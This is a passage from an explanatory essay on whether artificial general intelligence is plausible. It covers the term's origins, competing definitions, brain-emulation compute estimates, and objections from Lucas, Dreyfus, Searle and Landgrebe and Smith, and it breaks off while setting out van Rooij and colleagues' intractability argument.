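# The plausibility of artificial general intelligence, and the argument that the term presupposes its own existence

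## What "AGI" means and what it would be for it to be plausible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do only one thing, such as playing chess. According to Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has AGI in its mission statement, and the idea has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

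People who study AGI disagree about whether it can exist, whether current methods will produce it, and whether it already exists. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company thinks the model likely marks the onset of AGI, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Whether Astra or any other system is AGI depends first on what the term means.

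Astra is a large language model. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first tune those numbers until the program is good at predicting the next word of a text. Musser notes that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which helps explain why a model trained on word prediction can also translate or write code. When developers connect such a model to tools and let it carry a job through many steps, they call the result an agent. Astra, for instance, can work in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs.

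Researchers compare AI systems with one another, or with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine that does well on a human exam may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

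### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns the arms race that self-replicating factories might set off. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that equal or outdo the brain in speed and complexity, can reason with general knowledge, and could fill almost any role in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

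Hardly anyone picked up the phrase, and it was later coined again. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy people because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. Legg, now at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a co-author of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which dates the coinage to 2001.

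The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing term, "strong AI", but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a machine like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "AGI" carried no such commitment. Goertzel did not think "AGI" was perfect either, and conceded that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

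The group wanted a name for the field's original ambition. The founders of AI in the 1950s had hoped for machines with the full range of human abilities, but by the 1990s most researchers worked on single tasks, and Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Mitchell describes the new name as an attempt to get back to the old goal after projects like Deep Blue. Scientific American also reports the view of Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, that the term was "a pejorative" that split the field into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the supposedly narrow projects later contributed to machine intelligence.

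The meaning has changed since then. Mitchell observes that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, the common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call artificial superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability.

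### Three definitions

The best-known definition is commercial. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition is useful because it relies on something people already measure, the price of work. But the charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. The definition also leaves out signs of intelligence that people do not pay for. OpenAI has not made the wording more precise since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define the term.

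Google DeepMind's proposal replaces the single finish line with a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on "levels of AGI", rate a system separately for breadth and for performance. Deep Blue, which played chess better than almost any human and could do nothing else, rates high on performance and low on breadth. On the breadth side a system is either narrow or general, and "general" means that it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the task of learning new skills. The performance side compares it with adults who have the skill in question:

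| Level | Performance on most tasks in its range |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Competent AGI" is a system that does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many older definitions, including Legg's. They require only that a system be able to do the tasks, not that anyone use it for them, because law, cost or public unease might keep a capable system out of use. But they do not settle which tasks count or how many a system must pass.

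What counts as human-level performance depends on which people a machine is compared with. In their follow-up, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose comparing each AI system's performance on every faculty with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A machine could beat the median of that sample at legal reasoning and still lose to nearly every lawyer, so "better than half of people" is a lower standard here than in the 2023 paper. They give profiles only for hypothetical systems and consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as learning and attention.

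A much more abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Strictly speaking it defines intelligence, and AGI only by extension. Legg and Hutter collected expert definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent (here simply anything that acts, whether a program, an animal or a person) sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations and a reward. A game of chess is an environment in this sense, and so is a maze or a series of bets on coin tosses. The intelligence of an agent π is

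Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

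Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Under these weights, agents that guess the sensible way score higher.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner, which keeps a table of what it has seen and done, picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Surprisingly, the learner scores higher, because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in chess but is helpless everywhere else, and chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight.

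The measure is so general that no one can calculate its score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. It can only be approximated, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The measure can rank one agent as more general than another, but it doesn't specify which score counts as "human" or "AGI", so people have to set those thresholds themselves.

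These differences can change whether a given system counts as AGI. Suppose a company builds a program that beats 60% of trained adults at most desk tasks and learns new ones readily, but needs a person to check on it every hour. It would be a Competent AGI under the DeepMind levels. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it is not highly autonomous. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a score, but the formula sets no threshold for AGI.

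Suppose a second program works alone for months and outperforms people at most paid work, but cannot acquire any skill its developers did not train into it. It seems to meet the charter's definition. It probably would not count as general under DeepMind's definition, which includes learning new skills, and it would lose reward in every Legg and Hutter environment that requires adapting to something new. So none of these definitions is simply stricter than the others.

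People have already disagreed about whether existing systems are AGI because they defined the term differently. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that current language models were AGI because generality was the key property and the models had it. That same year, Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but also wanted reliable performance, and they rated the same models as Emerging on the DeepMind scale. They placed OpenAI's definition three levels higher, at Exceptional, though this is debatable because OpenAI's charter mentions no percentile. Critics doubt that the term refers to anything definite, but a speaker who defines it can at least say what would count as success.

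### Five questions about plausibility

The claim that AGI is plausible runs together several questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

1. Is AGI possible in principle? It is if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out.
2. Is it feasible? That requires a way to build it with time, data, energy and computing power that people could really have.
3. Does the present path lead there? Developers now train large neural networks on a great deal of data, and then improve them through reinforcement learning (rewarding the attempts that succeed), longer reasoning and work as agents.
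4. Is it already here?
5. Is the question well formed? If "AGI" has no definite meaning, nobody can answer the rest.

Showing that AGI is possible in principle would not show that it is feasible, that current methods will lead to it, or that it is near. Perfect chess is possible in principle, because a machine could work through every continuation from the opening position, but there are more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, and no computer will ever finish that search. A goal may also be feasible but not achievable by the methods people are using. Powered flight was feasible, but the inventors who strapped on feathered wings did not achieve it. Even researchers using the right approach may still have a long way to go.

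The inference does hold in the other direction, because if some existing system is an AGI, then AGI is possible and feasible. Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible must therefore also deny that any current system qualifies, and whether one does depends on the definition. For example, someone can consistently accept that Emerging AGI has existed since 2023 while doubting that anyone will build Exceptional AGI.

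"Plausible" is a vague word that in ordinary use covers anything from "not absurd" to "quite likely". It helps to distinguish the claims that AGI is possible, probable and inevitable, each of which is stronger than the last. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but the chance is about one in a million. Similarly, an argument that no law of nature forbids AGI would, if it succeeded, show that AGI is possible but not how probable it is. Even a strong case that AGI is probable would not show that it is inevitable, because a ban, a war or a loss of funding might still prevent it.

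### What a presupposition is

Some ways of talking about AGI take an answer to these questions for granted. Linguists and philosophers call something that a sentence takes for granted a presupposition, and the usual test is whether it remains when a speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Someone who says "Anna has sold her car" assumes that Anna had a car to sell, and so does someone who says "Anna has not sold her car" or asks "Has Anna sold her car?" "The arrival of AGI will transform medicine" appears to work the same way. A sceptic who replies that it will not transform medicine disputes the effect but leaves the arrival unchallenged.

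## Whether any machine could have general intelligence

The usual argument that AGI is possible in principle starts from people, who already have general intelligence. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. A computer with enough memory and speed could simulate a brain closely enough to do the brain's intellectual work.
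4. Therefore a machine could have general intelligence.

The first premise is hard to deny because most definitions of AGI use people as the standard. Critics dispute the other two, or object that a machine might do everything an intelligent person does and still lack something essential to a mind.

### Turing's and Chalmers's versions

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, supplied the idea behind the third premise. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes machines that jump between a limited number of definite states. One example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table of positions and lever settings is enough to work out everything the wheel will do, so a computer that stores the table can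 imitate the wheel. With the right table, enough storage and enough speed, the computer can imitate any other machine of this kind, a property Turing called universality.

A year later, Turing (1951) applied the idea to brains in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that this requires three things. The brain's behaviour must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, though the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy made this impossible. The computer must be big enough, which Turing guessed meant at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester computer he was using. Somebody must also write the program. Turing compared the programmer to a man on a desert island trying to write a treatise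 on family life on Mars, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

A brain does not click between definite states as the wheel does. Turing granted that a small error in measuring a nerve impulse could make a large difference to what happens next, but he replied that an imitation doesn't have to get every detail right. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and is always slightly inaccurate. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for π. But it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds, and then nobody could easily tell the two machines apart by their answers. Chance events in the brain can be treated the same way, because a computer with a source of random numbers can reproduce the odds of an event without predicting the event itself. The argument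 therefore requires only a machine that behaves as a brain might, not one that forecasts what a particular brain will do.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers gives a more ambitious version, arguing that human-level AI will arrive, whereas the four-step argument concludes only that it could exist. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that emulating it would produce AI of at least human level. He concludes that such AI will exist within centuries "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate opposition stops the work. At the time, he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

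Someone can resist both versions by denying that the brain is purely physical. On the view associated with Descartes, a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what the body does, so a simulation of the physical parts alone might behave differently. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for a nonphysical influence on behaviour that no machine could reproduce. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

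His second argument relies on evolution rather than on copying brains. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so he argues that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and Chalmers concedes that it may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Its success on Earth tells us little about how much luck it needed, since we could only ask the question if intelligence had evolved here. Still, if evolution worked by ordinary physical processes, then such processes can produce general intelligence, whether or not a digital computer can imitate them.

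### The arithmetic of brain emulation

A common estimate of the computing power that a brain simulation would take multiplies three numbers. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, the cells that carry its signals (the usual count is 86 billion). Each has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 connections, called synapses, to other neurons. Suppose that every synapse passes on one signal a second and that a computer spends one arithmetical operation on each signal. With 1,000 connections per neuron, that makes

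10^11 × 10^3 × 1 = 10^14 operations a second.

With 10,000 connections and ten signals a second, the result is

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 operations a second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects many estimates of this type, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17 calculations a second. Their rough agreement only weakly confirms them, because nearly all use the same method and differ mainly in how many synapses they count and how often they suppose neurons fire. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with about 10^9 calculations a second, then scaled up to the whole brain and got 10^14.

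Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks that many of these estimates assume too much firing. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 signals per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He prefers a rate between 0.1 and 1 per second. After also allowing for learning and for the processing that determines when neurons fire, he finds 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform around 10^14 operations a second, so ten of them would reach that figure.

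These numbers depend on how much biological detail a simulation must include. Carlsmith reports estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for different levels of detail:

| What the simulation tracks | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their electrical spikes | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of the cells' metabolism | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

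The premise that a computer could simulate a brain is most secure at the molecular level, where the simulation leaves out the least. Such a simulation would need about 10^43 operations a second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, manages about 4 × 10^17, so the simulation would take some 25 trillion trillion such machines, which is possible in principle but not in practice. Current computers can run a model of whole populations of neurons, but nobody has shown that such a coarse model would do what a brain does. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a workshop on brain emulation, most expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes and metabolism, though the attendees were not a neutral sample.

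Physics gives some reason to think that the levels of simulation that need the most computation are unnecessary. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Sandberg's later calculation it can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. A simulation running 10^43 operations a second would mostly track molecular movements that do no computing. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but he puts the chance below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second.

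A count of operations does not show how to program the machine. Someone must still find the program, or train a network until it has the right connections, and training takes far more operations than using the trained network. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier uses about 10^10 operations on a picture but needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, to learn the task. The count also excludes memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons in 2005, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days.

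The standard multiplication also leaves out much of the biology. Neurons release chemicals that spread between cells and alter the behaviour of whole groups, and glia, the brain's other cells, may do more than maintenance. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it is unresolved which of these details a faithful emulation needs. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes a complete understanding of what each neuron is doing as currently impossible.

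The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to simulate a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues have since reported worm models that reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, a map of the human brain would cost around $10 trillion. Their companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030, or $100 billion for a human brain, and identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead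 of hardware and algorithms.

These obstacles make brain emulation look distant, which weakens Chalmers's "before long" more than it weakens the claim that AGI is possible. They also matter only for building AGI by copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" if it reproduces a system's outputs through the same internal causes, and a "simulation" if only the outputs need to match. A language model trained on somebody's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. AGI requires only general ability, by whatever internal means, so it does not have to reproduce a particular person's memories. A researcher quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", because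 they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known mathematical objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose has developed it since 1989. They argue that a mathematician can do something no computer can.

The argument relies on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can print out its theorems one by one. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

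1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a certain mathematician can prove. Its results are the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. Gödel's method yields a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F does not prove it.
3. If F did prove G, F could also verify that it had done so and would thereby prove that G is false. F would be inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G, and G is true.
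5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. As F could have been any system, no machine matches the mathematician.

The mistake is in step 5. The reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Since F is supposed to prove everything the mathematician can prove, the mathematician would have to establish that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and nobody has shown that people can do this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made essentially this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

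The history of mathematics gives little reason for confidence on this point. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction that the logician Gottlob Frege had missed in the system he had spent much of his career building. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is what they would accept as beyond doubt after doing so. But they could still be sure that their beliefs were free of contradiction without having proved it. A machine that matched an actual mathematician might also have a program so long and complicated that the mathematician could not recognise it as a description of their own reasoning, let alone find its G.

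People also have blind spots much like the machine's. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. We would not conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Turing addressed an early form of the objection in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, and another machine might answer it correctly. Turing also expected a machine that learned from experience to make mistakes, as people do. Such a machine need not behave like a consistent formal system when it does mathematics.

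Even a sound version of the argument would not rule out AGI. No ordinary intellectual task consists of deciding one's own Gödel sentence, so a machine could fail at that and still match people at law, medicine and most of mathematics. Penrose himself thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers observes that if such processes give people their insight, engineers might build a device that uses them too. That device would be a machine, though not a computer in the ordinary sense.

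### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, researchers mostly tried to write down what people know as symbols and explicit rules. Dreyfus thought this misunderstood what it is to know how to do something. A learner driver may change gear by following a rule about speed. With experience, the driver changes gear without thinking of a rule, often at the right moment for reasons no rule mentions, and would drive worse if they stopped to think of one.

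His deeper point concerns the background that makes things relevant. Suppose a host says "It's getting late." A guest usually knows whether this is a remark about the time or a request to leave. To capture that knowledge, a programmer might write rules about the hour, the host's tone and how well the two know each other, but would then need more rules for when each of those applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus held that people have this background because they have bodies that get tired, needs that make some things matter, and a culture they grew up in. He thought they escape the regress because the background isn't a store of facts.

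Turing had considered a simpler form of this argument. A driver's rule might be to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could show both at once. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every situation, but he denied that this shows people cannot be machines. A rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, whereas a law of behaviour is a regularity in how the body works, such as squeaking when pinched. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still always obey laws of behaviour, and a simulation would have to reproduce the laws rather than the rules. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system, as long as it works below the level of symbols.

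Much of the objection does not apply to systems that learn. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, and nobody wrote rules for choosing its moves. Its skill lies in the strengths of a network's connections, and its developers would struggle to state it as advice to a player. Language models likewise learn from examples how people use a remark about the time. The computer still follows exact instructions for the arithmetic, but these are more like Turing's laws of behaviour than a rulebook for conversation. Dreyfus was right that expertise does not consist of explicit rules, but he was wrong if he meant that a digital computer could therefore never have it.

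The part about the body is harder to judge. Dreyfus returned to neural networks in the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. There are always many ways for a network to generalise from its examples to new cases. He argued that a network which learned from its own experience would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. A language model has none of these, but it learns from an immense amount of text by people who do, and how much of the background comes through in the text is an empirical matter. Turing thought a machine could learn without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood but received an education because she and her teacher had found a way to communicate. Her case shows that some senses are dispensable, but she had a body and a family, so it doesn't show that all bodily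 experience is dispensable.

Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher of science, updated the objection in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He argued that computers lack the tacit knowledge and the grasp of cause and effect that people gain by acting in the world, and that they will not acquire humanlike intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act. If intelligence requires a body and a childhood, engineers could try to give a robot something like both, and Turing had already proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. Fjelland's argument, if it succeeds, therefore applies only to computers that do not take part in the world. Current software agents are an intermediate case, because they can act and observe the results, but mainly inside other software.

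Dreyfus also warned against treating early successes as first steps towards a distant goal. That is a criticism of how people predict progress, and it doesn't show what machines could or couldn't do.

### Searle and the difference between understanding and performance

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English instruction book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers could have come from a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

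Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding, and it works only if the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the room could answer questions on law, physics and cookery equally well, it would meet a definition of AGI based on what a system can do. Searle could accept this while denying that anything in the room understood the answers. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded our bodies with our brains as machines, but he rejected the idea that a program alone could make something think.

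One common reply to the thought experiment is that the man is only part of the system, as a neuron is only part of a brain, and that the whole room might understand Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Turing had earlier faced a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that we judge other people by what they say and do, so anyone who insists on *being* the machine to find out whether it thinks should also doubt that other people think.

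The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. Most people would hesitate to call it intelligent, however well it talked. Nobody could build it, because the number of possible conversations is too great. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine with such abilities must therefore compute its answers instead of storing them all, though this doesn't show that the computation involves understanding.

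Chalmers sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. This is fair for the practical question, because a system that designed drugs or weapons better than any person would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. It would not be a fair reply to Searle, who was writing about the mind. His argument would count against AGI only if a lack of understanding caused failures that programming could not fix. The Chinese room gives no reason to expect such failures, because Searle stipulated that the room has none.

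### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue directly that AGI is impossible. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, examined their case at length. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out, the core of the argument is this:

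1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain, or "neurocognitive system", in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. The brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in this way.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" in a technical sense. The behaviour of such a system depends on more than its last step or two, and averages over time or over many cases lose important information. Conversation is one of their main examples. What a speaker means may depend on a remark from an hour ago or on what the speaker intends at that moment, and averages over other people's conversations may not reveal it. A system that learns from statistics needs a representative sample, and they maintain that none exists for language. They add that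 even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail because its errors grow exponentially.

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a limit of current techniques. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine conflicts with established laws of physics. They also mention the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about the brain. They write that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of mathematical model, and they accept that mathematicians will discover new types. They appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a sufficiently radical discovery. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer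 ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. People predict one another poorly, misunderstand puns and crash cars, but still count as intelligent. A self-driving car would match a human driver if it caused as few serious accidents overall, even if it were not provably safe. Rapaport suggests that an imperfect model may be necessary as well as sufficient, since a mind that tried to take in every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act.

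This reply matters most against the claim about exponential errors, and Turing's treatment of the differential analyser helps to explain why. Weather is a complex system, and a forecaster cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, because small errors in today's measurements grow too fast. But a computer model can still produce a realistic year of Parisian weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the brain it copied and still think perfectly well. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the simulation must stop being intelligent, and the growth of errors alone does not show that.

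Their first premise is doubtful too. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that the only way to the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder could be long enough. Many AI researchers do not try to copy the brain, and a machine could do the same intellectual work by a different method. Landgrebe and Smith also held that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport could say that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he insisted that it did not understand what it was saying. That reservation repeats Searle's point about understanding, so it does not support Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, which was about performance.

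Rapaport's reply does not show that a generally intelligent machine can be built. Refuting a proof of impossibility does not supply a method, the new mathematics may never be found, and a model imperfect enough to build might be too imperfect to be generally intelligent. A more recent claimed proof holds that learning human-level AI from data is intractable. If correct, it would rule out training such a machine with practical resources but leave open whether one could exist.

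## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Lucas, Dreyfus, and Landgrebe and Smith all doubted that a computer could do what a brain does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that it could. They treat human cognition as a form of computation, which means that some algorithm already produces human behaviour. But they claim that nobody could find that algorithm, or even a poor imitation of it, by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

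They argue against the belief that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI, and soon. They present a mathematical proof that producing AGI this way is intractable, and conclude that any AI built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy", something that looks like a mind but is very different from one. If the proof were sound, it would refute the belief without anyone having to build or test a system.

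### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. Suppose one method takes n² steps and another takes 2^n. For an input of size 100, the first method takes 10,000 steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes almost instantly. The second takes about 10^30 steps, which would keep the same computer running for about 40 trillion years.

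The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so their result depends on this assumption too.

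### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI and works under ideal conditions. Real developers train their systems largely on text scraped from the internet, with errors and missing context. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data, as much as the available time allows, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use examples of human behaviour to find an algorithm A that meets this condition:

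Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- D is the probability distribution from which the examples come. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- s is a situation drawn at random from D and written as a string of n binary digits, so a larger n allows more complex situations.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
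- B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and |B_s| is how many there are.
- Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] is the probability that the algorithm's behaviour is one of these humanlike ones.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat random guessing.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are acceptable in each situation. An algorithm that picks at random is right 1% of the time. If ε is 0.0001, Dr. Ingenia's algorithm has to be right only 1.01% of the time. Over 10,000 situations, that is 101 acceptable responses, compared with about 100 from random guessing.

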